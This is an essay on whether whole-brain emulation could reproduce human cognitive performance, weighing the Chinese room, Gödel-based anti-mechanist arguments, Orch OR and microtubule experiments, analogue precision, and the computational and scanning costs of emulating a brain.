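Many objections to emulation say that it would lack some inner feature of a mind, such as understanding. The most famous is in Searle's (1980) *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, which argues against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching symbols by shape. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back answers indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He still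 doesn't understand any Chinese, and he has everything that a computer running the same program would have. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

Some of Searle's critics answered that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Others proposed something very like an emulation, a program that simulates each neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responded by imagining that the man follows instructions for turning valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse. The pipes produce answers in Chinese, but Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand them, because the pipes copy the pattern of the firing but not the causal powers by which a brain produces understanding.

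In each version of Searle's story, the system gives the right answers. He says that a system could duplicate a native speaker's inputs and outputs and still understand nothing, and he has no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind. On his view, an emulated mathematician might prove new theorems without understanding any mathematics. His argument therefore doesn't challenge step 2, but it doesn't support it either, because he assumes that the rule book and the pipes would work.

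Searle remarks that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to make anyone wet, and that a simulation of lactation yields no milk. But although a simulated storm produces no water, a mathematician's output is a proof, and a computer that prints a valid proof has produced a real one. The adding machine in Searle's own example gives correct sums without understanding them. The emulation would need a suitable robot for tasks that require hands, such as surgery, but that is a matter of equipment.

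Chalmers (2014) generalises the point in *Mind Uploading*. Some properties depend only on how a system's parts affect one another, and a good enough simulation preserves them, so a simulated computer is a computer. Wetness isn't one of these properties. Chalmers thinks consciousness is, but Searle disagrees. Chandaria and colleagues conclude that Searle's argument rests on an answer to this question but doesn't establish it. Chalmers and Searle can agree about the proof despite their disagreement about consciousness.

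### Block's machine with the intelligence of a toaster

Ned Block's objection, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing behind it. He imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. They store the list in a machine. Each time an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with all the lines typed so far, by both sides, and prints the next line.

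Such a machine could never be built in practice, but it would answer sensibly for an hour whatever anyone typed. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, and whose brilliant play is therefore no evidence that he is clever.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, contends that his machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. But even if Block is right that good answers are not enough, his objection applies to some simulations and not to an emulation, which goes through the brain's own steps. Block also denies that intelligence requires processing like ours, since he would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked on quite different principles. He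 thinks his machine lacks a certain "richness", which may involve general principles of learning and problem solving. A faithful emulation would have whatever richness the original brain had, so Block's 1981 argument gives no reason to call it unintelligent. His other doubts about machine minds concern consciousness.

### Consciousness as a biological process

His recent paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* takes up those doubts. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog summary, Block separates a brain's computations from the biological mechanisms that carry them out. For example, a circuit that uses ions and a circuit that uses electrons might both pass on a signal only when two inputs arrive together. They perform the same computation with different mechanisms. Block thinks consciousness may require the biological mechanisms, which an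 emulation would not reproduce even though it would reproduce the computation.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth also denies that computation is enough for consciousness. He ties consciousness to our nature as living organisms, and he treats whether a machine is conscious as a separate question from whether it is intelligent. A person could accept all of this and still expect an emulated mathematician to do excellent mathematics.

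Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru come closer to a real conflict. They argue that brains compute differently from digital machines, combining continuous and discrete processes so that nobody can cleanly separate one scale of activity from another. They offer this as an account of consciousness, but if the inseparability also affects behaviour, then scale separation fails and there is no prospect of emulation. The objection would then be that a coarse model represents neurons inaccurately, which researchers can investigate without a theory of consciousness.

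Eric Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* identifies the kind of biological view that matters here. On this view, computers of familiar designs would lack some large-scale function or behaviour that consciousness requires, perhaps because they have no metabolism or don't organise themselves in the right way. If so, the difference should be visible in what they do. A biological theorist who thinks that a computer could match all of a person's abilities and still feel nothing can accept step 2.

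### Judging by outputs

Chalmers stipulates that only outputs count, so Searle's and Block's objections don't affect his argument. Pigliucci, who heard him lecture on the subject in 2009, complained that he never defined intelligence. In the published paper, Chalmers shows how to avoid relying on a general notion of intelligence by comparing systems on a particular capacity, such as programming or a specific kind of reasoning. For example, researchers can test whether an emulated mathematician matches the original by giving both the same problems.

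Researchers have no comparable test for consciousness, and opinion about it is deeply divided. *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25 per cent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent expected it by 2100. An argument that depended on agreement about consciousness would therefore remain unsettled for a long time.

The stipulation narrows the conclusion, which no longer covers understanding. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers claims that the argument still works if intelligence is equated with understanding. But that version works only for people who already think an emulation would understand. Searle doesn't, so he would again oppose the argument, and its defenders do better to keep to outputs.

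### Whether any task requires consciousness

No stipulation can rule out that consciousness contributes to cognitive performance. Cases of brain damage give hints for and against this. In 1974 the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues described a patient, D.B., who had lost part of his visual cortex and reported seeing nothing in much of his left visual field. When asked to guess, he could point to lights there and tell an X from an O, so some visual tasks don't need awareness. Yet people with this condition, called blindsight, seldom use such visual information unless someone prompts them, which might mean that awareness helps. The damage removed brain tissue as well as awareness, so these cases can't show which loss is responsible.

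An emulation could test whether consciousness affects cognitive performance. Suppose consciousness contributes something to mathematical insight, and an emulation of a mathematician's brain gets every physical step right but isn't conscious. The emulation should then fail at problems the mathematician can solve. It should also make errors in predicting individual neurons, because the missing contribution has to reach the mathematician's hand or mouth through neurons, and some of those neurons would fire when the emulation predicted they wouldn't.

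Chalmers describes a procedure that would look for such errors one part at a time. Tiny devices attach to neurons, learn to predict their behaviour, and replace them one by one. If every replacement responds exactly as its neuron did, the person goes on behaving as before, and still claims to be conscious. Chalmers uses the case to argue that consciousness would survive. He thinks it could hardly vanish with the loss of one neuron, and that if it faded gradually, people would be badly mistaken about their own experience without noticing. The conclusion about performance depends on whether such exact replacements are possible, which the thought experiment assumes but an experimenter would have to find out.

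If the copy failed, researchers would first check whether the scan had missed some synapses or the model was too coarse, so the failure would not immediately prove the dualist right. The dualist would have a serious case if the copy kept failing at the same kinds of problem after every physical correction, and if neurons in living brains departed from the physical predictions during exactly those tasks. If the copy passed, either it would be conscious or the tasks would not have required consciousness, and its performance would be computable in both cases. Asking the copy whether it was conscious would not help, since it would give the answer the original would have given.

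## The view that human thought is not computable

Even if every event in the brain has a physical cause, a computer might be unable to reproduce what the brain does. A process can obey exact laws and still produce results that no step-by-step procedure could. Penrose thinks the brain contains such a process. If he is right, step 2 of the emulation argument is false even though step 1 is true.

### The physical Church–Turing thesis

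People who infer that a process is computable because it is physical usually rely on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a physical process can. This is easy to confuse with the original Church–Turing thesis of the 1930s, which is that a Turing machine can work out anything a person can work out by following a definite procedure with pencil and paper. Mathematicians accept the original thesis almost universally, partly because several very different definitions of a definite procedure turned out to cover exactly the same functions. But their agreement is not evidence about neurons, which don't work by following such procedures.

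The physical thesis is a conjecture about nature that mathematics alone can't prove, because it covers every process that physics permits and nobody has a complete list. The main evidence for it is that scientists can calculate the predictions of their best theories as accurately as they need, and that nobody has built a device that outdoes a Turing machine. But exact equations don't guarantee computability. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a wave that starts in a shape a computer can calculate to any accuracy and develops, under the ordinary wave equation, into one that a computer can't. No real material has the infinitely fine detail this example requires, but the example shows that the thesis could be false.

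Strictly speaking, the thesis also fails for truly random events, since no program can predict them. Sandberg and Bostrom answer that a program can imitate the brain's randomness with a pseudorandom number generator that takes long enough to repeat, or use a physical source of random numbers attached to the computer. They think it very unlikely that an emulation would need true randomness.

The emulation argument relies on only a small part of the thesis, because step 2 concerns only the brain. An uncomputable process inside a black hole would refute the thesis without affecting the argument.

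### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

Lucas's case against step 2 rests on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer could apply mechanically. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. (*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) notes that his original version assumed a slightly stronger condition than consistency, which later mathematicians removed.)

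Gödel also showed how to construct such a statement. He gave every formula and proof a number, so facts about proofs became facts about numbers. He then built an arithmetical statement, G, that is true exactly when the system has no proof of G. If the system proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, so G is true.

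Lucas used this result to argue that no machine can match a mathematician:

1. Suppose a computer could match everything a certain mathematician can establish about whole numbers. Then some formal system F proves exactly the statements she can establish.
2. Her reasoning is consistent, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F can't prove its own Gödel statement, G(F).
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
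5. She can therefore establish something that F can't prove, which contradicts the supposition.

Anand's *The Mechanist's Challenge* quotes a 1996 talk in which Lucas put this argument as a series of questions. Anyone who offers a program as a model of the mind must first vouch that it is consistent, because an inconsistent system would affirm anything. Lucas then asks whether the program can prove its Gödel statement. If it can, it is inconsistent, and he need not examine it further.

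Most critics reject the claim that the mathematician can see that G(F) is true. From Gödel's reasoning, she can conclude only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and for the usual systems of arithmetic, F can prove that conditional too. To go further than F, she would have to know that F is consistent, and since F stands for her own powers of reasoning, this means knowing that she will never contradict herself. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman.

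Feeling certain that a set of axioms is consistent is not enough to show that it is. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be truths of logic, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

It would be even harder to know that F is consistent if F came from an emulation. The program would contain rules for billions of neurons, and F would be the set of arithmetical statements that the emulation would eventually assert. Reading the program would not reveal whether any two of those statements conflicted. Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that Gödel's theorem does not rule out the possibility that a mind is a machine that cannot work out which machine it is.

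Suppose Lucas had been emulated. Given a description of its own program, the emulation would say it could see that its Gödel statement was true, just as Lucas would. If it then counted that statement as something it had established, its system would be inconsistent. The original Lucas would have made the same mistake, so the argument would not show any difference in their performance.

Lucas replied that people's contradictions are slips that they correct, whereas an inconsistent machine would go on to prove that 0 = 1. It would do this if it drew every logical consequence of its axioms, but an emulation would draw only the consequences that the person would draw, and would correct its slips as the person would. According to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022), Turing had already suggested that giving up consistency was the obvious way to reconcile computable intelligence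 with Gödel's theorem.

Penrose developed the argument in a series of works from 1989 onwards. According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), he concluded that mathematicians do not establish truths by a method they could know to be sound, meaning one that never leads to a falsehood. A defender of emulation can accept this conclusion, because if natural selection built the method and billions of neurons carry it out, nobody should expect to be able to verify that it is sound.

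He also offered a subtler version, and *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes the central passage. A mathematician supposes that she is F. She trusts her own reasoning, so she concludes that F′, which is F plus this supposition, is sound and that G(F′) is true. But F′ can't prove G(F′), and she reached it using only what F′ contains. Penrose takes the contradiction to show that she isn't F. Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from her certainty that she is sound, and would arise whether or not she was a machine. The logician Peter Koellner has also argued that Penrose's reasoning probably has logical problems that can't be fixed.

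According to *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), Gödel concluded only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every Turing machine or some truths of arithmetic are absolutely unprovable. He believed the first, but his theorem doesn't decide between them. The emulation argument is compatible with absolute limits on human reason, because an emulation only has to match people, not exceed them.

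A newer reply is that machines don't have this blind spot. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) claims that standard arithmetic can verify its own consistency, if consistency is understood as the mathematician David Hilbert meant it, rather than as Gödel's formula expresses it. The objection to Lucas doesn't depend on this claim, because it requires only that people know no more about their own consistency than machines do.

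Another problem with Lucas's argument is that Gödel's theorem concerns what a system could prove with unlimited time, whereas a real mathematician proves a finite number of theorems in her life. A computer can print any finite list of theorems. This doesn't show how to write the program without already knowing the theorems, but it means that nobody can use Lucas's argument to identify a single test of cognitive performance that a person would pass and every machine would fail.

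### Penrose's new physics

Penrose regards the brain as physical, so his view requires some physical process in it to be uncomputable. Ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't provide one. A quantum computer can solve certain problems much faster than an ordinary computer, but a Turing machine with enough time and memory could calculate the probability of each possible result. Penrose therefore proposes a change to quantum mechanics.

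In quantum mechanics, matter can be in a superposition, a combination of different states such as two positions. A physicist who measures it finds only one of them, and the standard theory gives only the odds of each. Penrose suggests that gravity makes superpositions collapse without any measurement, after a time of about

$$t = \frac{\hbar}{E_G}$$

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E_G is the gravitational energy involved in separating the superposed arrangements of matter. The larger E_G is, the sooner the collapse. He also suggests that something uncomputable, and not pure chance, selects the arrangement that survives.

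The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this could happen in the brain's microtubules, hollow tubes of the protein tubulin that help cells keep their shape. In the theory he and Penrose developed, Orch OR (orchestrated objective reduction), tubulin molecules enter superpositions whose collapses influence neurons and produce moments of consciousness. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, report that the theory first set the collapse time at 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second, which required about 2 × 10^10 tubulins. Since 2014 its defenders have also used a time of 10^−7 seconds, which requires about 10^15.

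Orch OR contradicts step 2 only if superpositions in the brain last long enough, gravity ends them, the outcomes are uncomputable, and those outcomes change what a person says and does. Most of the scientific dispute has been about how long the superpositions last.

The obstacle is decoherence, in which contact with the surroundings destroys a superposition. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how fast this happens. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, all those ions would be both inside and outside, and one collision with any of them would be enough to destroy the superposition. For N ions that each undergo Λ collisions a second, it lasts about

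$$\tau \approx \frac{1}{N\Lambda}$$

A single ion would keep its superposition for about 10^−14 seconds, so a million of them would keep theirs for about 10^−20 seconds. Tegmark calculated that an electrical disturbance travelling along a microtubule would stay in superposition for 10^−13 seconds. Neural events take between 10^−3 and 10^−1 seconds, so even the longest of these estimates is ten orders of magnitude shorter than the fastest neural events.

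Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, accept Tegmark's point about whole neurons and say that Orch OR never relied on whole neurons being in superposition. But they argue that he analysed the wrong microtubule model. In his formula, the decoherence time is inversely proportional to the distance between the superposed positions. He used 24 nanometres, the width of a microtubule, while Orch OR requires a separation about the size of an atomic nucleus, some ten million times smaller. That change alone lengthens his estimate from 10^−13 seconds to about 10^−6. With further corrections for tubulin's electrical properties, they reach 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds, and they suggest that ordered water and a surrounding protein gel could extend the time to between 10^−2 and 10^−1 seconds.

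Another recalculation, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, gives a decoherence time of 10^−9 seconds on one model of how microtubules interact with their surroundings and 10^−16 seconds on another. The estimates therefore depend heavily on the model, and Tegmark's calculation does not settle how long coherence lasts in microtubules. The longest times require protective conditions that nobody has demonstrated in a living brain.

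Tegmark also argues that a well-protected quantum process would lose its superposition as soon as it communicated with the neurons. This rules out a lasting quantum state shared with neurons, but is a weaker objection to a process that finishes in isolation and then passes on its result, as a quantum computer does.

### The microtubule experiments

Since then, researchers have looked directly for quantum effects in microtubules. Ma and Wang describe experiments in which energy from light spread about 6.6 nanometres along microtubules. Ordinary hopping from molecule to molecule didn't easily explain this spread. The anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane shortened the distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres respectively, according to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*. Another group found that tens of thousands of light-absorbing units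 in microtubule networks can emit ultraviolet light collectively, a quantum effect called superradiance.

These results weaken the argument that warm, wet tissue rules out quantum effects. But 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin unit, about 8 nanometres, and Orch OR needs superpositions that involve billions of these units or more. Most of the evidence also comes from preparations outside the living brain.

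In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave eight rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and timed how long isoflurane took to make them unconscious. They counted a rat as unconscious when it failed to right itself after being turned on its back. The average time rose by 69 seconds, and seven of the eight rats took longer than before. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

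The drug sessions always followed the control sessions, so the rats could have developed a tolerance to the anaesthetic. The team's most cautious estimate of the effect of tolerance is 40 seconds. Without eight outlying results, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the whole increase ran from 13 to 43 seconds, so tolerance might account for much of it. But a separate analysis of four rats found no sign of tolerance when sessions were two days apart. Ma and Wang report that a study in mice broadly replicated the result with other drugs, and *Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory that ran the rat study, calls this a dramatic confirmation.

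Microtubules may well play some part in anaesthesia, but that part need not involve quantum effects. Microtubules carry materials around the neuron, and Khan and colleagues accept that an anaesthetic might work by disturbing this transport. They prefer the quantum explanation, partly because it predicted the result, but acknowledge that their findings are potentially consistent with classical theories.

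Evidence for quantum effects elsewhere in the brain is weaker. One team claims to have detected signs of entanglement, a quantum link between particles, in brain scans of awake people. Critics think pulsing blood or ordinary magnetic effects could produce the signal, and Ma and Wang found no independent replication. The physicist Matthew Fisher proposed that the spins of phosphorus nuclei store quantum information in calcium phosphate clusters. If he is right, calcium isotopes with different nuclear spins should affect anaesthesia differently, but an experiment in mice found no significant difference between two of them.

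None of these experiments tests whether the brain does anything uncomputable. Even if neurons used quantum effects, a computer could in principle calculate their behaviour as long as those effects followed standard quantum theory. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a clear example of a mental ability that no Turing machine could have would rule out emulating the brain on one. They suggest that repeated failures to emulate brains, if nothing else explained them, would be some evidence that such emulation is impossible. Researchers have no example of such an ability, and they have not yet made the serious attempts at emulation that could produce such failures.

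### A machine that uses the same physics

Chalmers replied to Penrose that engineers could build a machine around the same uncomputable process that Penrose attributes to the brain. If the process works in a brain, it is hard to see why nobody could ever make it work in a machine, so the reply succeeds as a defence of artificial intelligence.

But the reply gives up the claim that human-level performance is computable, and it also weakens the case for speed. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of transistors with neurons doesn't show how fast a device based on gravitational collapse could run. In Penrose's formula, a collapse that happens 1,000 times sooner requires 1,000 times as much gravitational energy, and therefore more matter in superposition or a greater separation between its positions. Either would make the superposition harder to protect. Engineers might find a better material than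 tubulin, but nobody can assume that the device would speed up as computer chips have.

Copying a particular person could also be a problem, because quantum mechanics forbids making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. If someone's abilities depended on such states, no scan could transfer those abilities intact. Chalmers's reply therefore supports the prospect of some machine with human abilities, but it does not support steps 2, 3 and 4 of the emulation argument.

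### Weights with infinitely many digits

Digital computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, while voltages and synaptic strengths seem to vary continuously. In the 1990s the computer scientists Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that an idealised neural network can compute more than a Turing machine if its connection strengths, or weights, can be any real numbers, including those with infinitely many digits. If the weights must be ratios of whole numbers, the network can compute only what a Turing machine can.

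The extra power comes from information stored in the weights. Suppose someone numbers all possible computer programs and chooses a weight whose nth binary digit is 1 if program n eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Turing proved that no procedure can calculate all these digits, but a network that already had the weight could read them one at a time. To read the hundredth digit, it would need to distinguish weights that differ by one part in 2^100, or about one part in 10^30.

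Noise makes that impossible in a brain. A neuron's voltage ranges from about −70 to +30 millivolts, a span of 100 millivolts. If noise blurs the voltage by a certain amount, the number of levels that the neuron can distinguish is roughly the span divided by the noise, and the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of that figure:

$$\text{bits} \approx \log_2\left(\frac{\text{voltage span}}{\text{noise}}\right)$$

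| Assumed noise | Distinguishable levels | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millivolt | 100 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 millivolts | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.0065 millivolts (heat alone) | about 15,000 | 13.9 |

The last row gives a lower limit on the noise. The random motion of charges at body temperature has an energy of about 4.2 × 10^−21 joules. In a neuron with a typical membrane capacitance of 100 picofarads, this makes the voltage fluctuate by about 6.5 microvolts. A program that stored the voltage as a 16-bit number would use steps of 1.5 microvolts, which is smaller than those fluctuations, and computers routinely use 32 or 64 bits.

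A neuron could reduce the noise by averaging repeated signals, but each extra bit of precision takes four times as many signals. Going from 10 bits to 100 would take 4^90 signals, or about 10^54. At 1,000 signals a second, this would take far longer than the age of the universe, and the synapse's strength would change in the meantime. In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved more generally that, under broad assumptions, even a small amount of noise leaves an analogue network with less computational power than a Turing machine.

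The missing digits can affect whether a neuron fires, because chaos can amplify differences too small to measure. But chaos amplifies noise too. The brain couldn't tell a meaningful hundredth digit from a random one, so it couldn't rely on that digit to solve a problem. An emulation would miss something useful only if what looks like random noise carried information, and Sandberg and Bostrom know of no evidence that it does.

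Brains also use discrete signals. Hagan and colleagues point out that synapses release transmitter in separate packets, so the chemical signal between neurons isn't continuous. They make this point to defend a quantum theory, but it also counts against the idea that ordinary synapses compute with infinitely precise numbers.

### Rules for thoughts and rules for neurons

In the early 1970s, many AI researchers hoped to reproduce intelligence by writing down facts as symbols and giving a program explicit rules for using them. Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that everyday skill doesn't work this way. A driver knows to stop at a red light, but also to go through it if a police officer waves her on. A programmer could add a rule for police officers, then another for people dressed as police officers, but each rule needs further rules about when it applies. A person relies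 instead on a practical sense of the situation that she has never put into words.

This was a serious objection to the AI of the time, but an emulation's rules describe how neurons behave, not what to do at a red light. The emulation applies rules such as the point-neuron equation at every time step, so it doesn't have to judge whether the situation calls for them. If the driver's practical sense comes from how her neurons are connected and respond, the emulation would have it too, even though nobody could put it into words.

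Dreyfus also stressed that people learn their skills by living in the world with a body. That is a reason to give an emulation either a robot body or a good simulated body and surroundings, but it doesn't show that the brain's activity is uncomputable.

### Computable but too expensive

Simulating a large quantum system can be computable and still take more time or memory than anyone could ever have, as is true of factoring a 600-digit number by repeated division. A qubit is a quantum unit with two basic states, and a full description of n qubits generally takes 2^n numbers, because the qubits can be in a superposition of every combination of those states. At 16 bytes a number, 50 qubits need about 18 million gigabytes. Each additional qubit doubles the requirement, and 300 qubits would need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Programmers can use shortcuts for some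 quantum systems, but nobody knows one that works for all of them.

Sandberg and Bostrom calculate what emulation would require if the microtubule theory were true. They estimate that the brain has 10^16 microtubules. If each stored one qubit and all of them formed a single quantum system, an ordinary computer would need 2^(10^16) bits to emulate it, a number about three thousand trillion digits long. If each neuron were instead a separate quantum computer, an emulation would have to model 10^11 of them with 130,000 qubits each, which is also infeasible on ordinary hardware.

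Even without quantum effects, microtubules could make emulation require an enormous amount of computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate that microtubules working as classical computers would perform 10^28 operations a second, more than five billion times El Capitan's speed. They doubt such estimates because, if each neuron contained that much computing power, evolution would have had little reason to keep so many neurons, which use a lot of energy.

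If the brain relied on large quantum states of the standard kind, human-level performance would be computable, but no digital computer could produce it by emulation at any useful speed. Step 2 would then be true and step 4 false. Sandberg and Bostrom think emulation might still be possible on a sufficiently large quantum computer, although present scanning methods would not capture the states it needed. They think an emulation is very unlikely to require quantum computation. Ordinary biological detail is more likely to make emulation require too much computation, if a model has to follow individual molecules to reproduce what a person can do.

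## The view that a scan cannot capture enough of a person

Someone can accept that every process in the brain is computable and still doubt that a scan of preserved tissue would capture the data needed to emulate a particular brain. If they are right, step 2 of the emulation argument is true but step 3 is false. This objection draws on laboratory experience of what happens to brain tissue when people try to preserve it, and it requires no new physics or theory of consciousness.

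The biologist P. Z. Myers had used electron microscopes on zebrafish brains only a few hundred micrometres long. In *and everyone gets a robot pony* (2012), he wrote that chemical fixation takes hundreds of milliseconds even in specimens that small, and that the cells begin to degenerate in that time. Slamming tissue against a block cooled with liquid helium fixes it in a tenth of a millisecond, but preservation is excellent only within about 5 micrometres of the surface, and by 20 micrometres ice crystals have disrupted the tissue. Myers concluded that a scan of a 1.5-kilogram human brain would record the brain as it died.

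He also listed what the scan would have to measure, including the chemical state of the genes in every cell nucleus, the rare molecules in every dendritic spine (the tiny bulges on which many synapses sit), the molecules in transit inside each cell, and the concentration of every ion in every compartment. He knew of no method that preserves all of this, let alone records it.

Myers's doubts about structure now look dated. In aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, technicians pump a fixative through the blood vessels and then cool the brain for storage. According to *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), the method preserves the connectome throughout an animal's brain and probably keeps most proteins and fats in place. But it stops all activity, and the differences in ion concentration across cell membranes disappear, as Myers expected.

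Losing those seems to matter less than he thought. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients keep their long-term memories. Sandberg and Bostrom expect an emulation to forget only the period just before the scan.

### What an image of a synapse doesn't show

A scan may not show how strong a synapse is, even if the synapse is perfectly preserved. Sandberg and Bostrom describe "silent" synapses, which lack AMPA receptors, the proteins that carry most fast excitation. Such a synapse has little or no effect on the receiving neuron until the right stimulation adds AMPA receptors, yet it looks like any other synapse under an electron microscope. A connectome made from electron microscope images could therefore include many connections that did almost nothing in the living person.

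Chemical labels could reveal the receptors. Expansion microscopy keeps these labels in place while swelling the tissue enough for a light microscope to show its synapses. But Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has tried the method on anything close to the scale of a human brain.

A neuron's response to its inputs also depends on its ion channels. Researchers who fit models to recordings find that quite different mixtures of channels can produce the same activity. But the mixtures that work lie in narrow, separate regions of the range of possible mixtures, so an estimate that is roughly right for every channel can still give the wrong behaviour. The neuron's shape is an unreliable guide to how it fires. For one common type of cortical neuron, some studies found that shape predicted the firing pattern and another found that it didn't.

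Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond, in addition to about ten major transmitters. Some neuromodulators spread through the fluid between cells, so a wiring diagram doesn't show where they go. Glia can also excite or inhibit nearby neurons. Including glia in full would increase the model's storage at least tenfold, but computation would grow by less because glial signals take seconds rather than milliseconds.

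A scan also can't show how a synapse will change. About 200 kinds of molecule take part in strengthening and weakening synapses. A single image shows the result of past changes but not the rules that governed them. Sandberg and Bostrom say that an emulation with fixed synapses would probably be a severely confused mind, unable to form new long-term memories. A mathematician in that state couldn't build on last week's work. The rules are probably much the same in neurons of the same type, so researchers could work them out from other brains, but they haven't yet done so for all the types that matter.

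Sandberg and Bostrom call getting a model's settings from images the "hardest and currently least understood issue" in turning scans into models. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying that relation to larger brains. This would help with what all brains share, but researchers would still have to guess a good deal about any one person.

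### The cost of each level of detail

Myers's list shows how much a brain contains, but an emulation needs only what affects the person's behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail and, for most of them, estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time.

| Level | What the model represents | Memory (terabytes) | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
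| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Individual neurons and their spikes | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Ion channels and voltages in separate parts of each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 |
| 7 | Also concentrations of proteins, and the activity of genes | 10^7 | 10^26 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 |
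| 9 | Also where in the cell those complexes are | 10^9 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 |

They gave no processing estimate for levels 1 and 2, which treat whole brain regions as units, or for level 11, the quantum level. The memory figure for level 4 comes from 10^15 synapses at 8 bytes each. Its processing figure of 10^18 operations a second seems to be a slip, because 10^15 synapses, with 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates a second, would need 10^19.

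In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the experts expected emulation to need a level from 4 to 6. Two thought parts of the model might need level 8 or 9, at least at first. Level 6 takes ten million times as much processing as level 4. The supercomputer El Capitan is about fast enough for the printed level 4 estimate, but level 5 would take several thousand such machines.

Newer estimates for simple models are lower. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, depending on whether the model treats the neuron as a point or divides it into five compartments. If human neurons need the same, simulating 86 billion of them would take roughly 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 operations a second and 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes of memory. The older and newer estimates assume different computing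 requirements for a simple model.

Scanning a whole human brain would also take a lot of storage, equipment and labour. Imaging at 25 nanometres instead of 10 would cut the data from zettabytes to between 128 and 180 exabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that finishing the electron microscopy within ten years would take about 30,000 microscopes running in parallel. Tracing the neurons might take even longer. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have imaged, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron they checked. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million working years. Better software has since cut the error rate by a factor of ten or more, so that figure is not a reliable forecast.

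A level 4 model would occupy 8,000 terabytes, about 1/250,000 of the space needed for the 10-nanometre images. Translating the images into the model would discard nearly all of their data, and the emulation would work only if none of the discarded detail mattered.

### When a model can leave detail out

Scale separation is what would make this safe. A model can ignore a lower level only if a few numbers at a higher level summarise its effects. Let y be the detailed state of the brain, φ the rule by which it changes, and c the operation that reduces the detail to a coarser state x = c(y). With f as the coarse model's own rule and I as the inputs, scale separation requires:

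$$c\big(\varphi(I, y)\big) \approx f\big(I, c(y)\big)$$

Summarising a brain and then running the summary for a moment must give nearly the same result as running the detailed brain for that moment and then summarising it. If two brains have the same summary but soon behave differently for reasons other than chance, the summary has left out something important.

An average can stand in for a large group of ion channels, but it is less accurate for a small one. Suppose a patch of membrane has 10,000 channels, and each is open half the time, independently of the others. About 5,000 are open at any moment, give or take 50, so a model that uses the average is typically wrong by about 1 per cent. With only 20 channels, about 10 are open, give or take 2, and the typical error is 22 per cent. Numbers this small are common in synapses. A dendritic spine with a volume of a tenth of a femtolitre contains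 only about six free calcium ions at rest. An average would be a poor model of such a spine, but an emulation might not have to follow every ion. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that it may be enough to reproduce the statistics, including the right amount of randomness.

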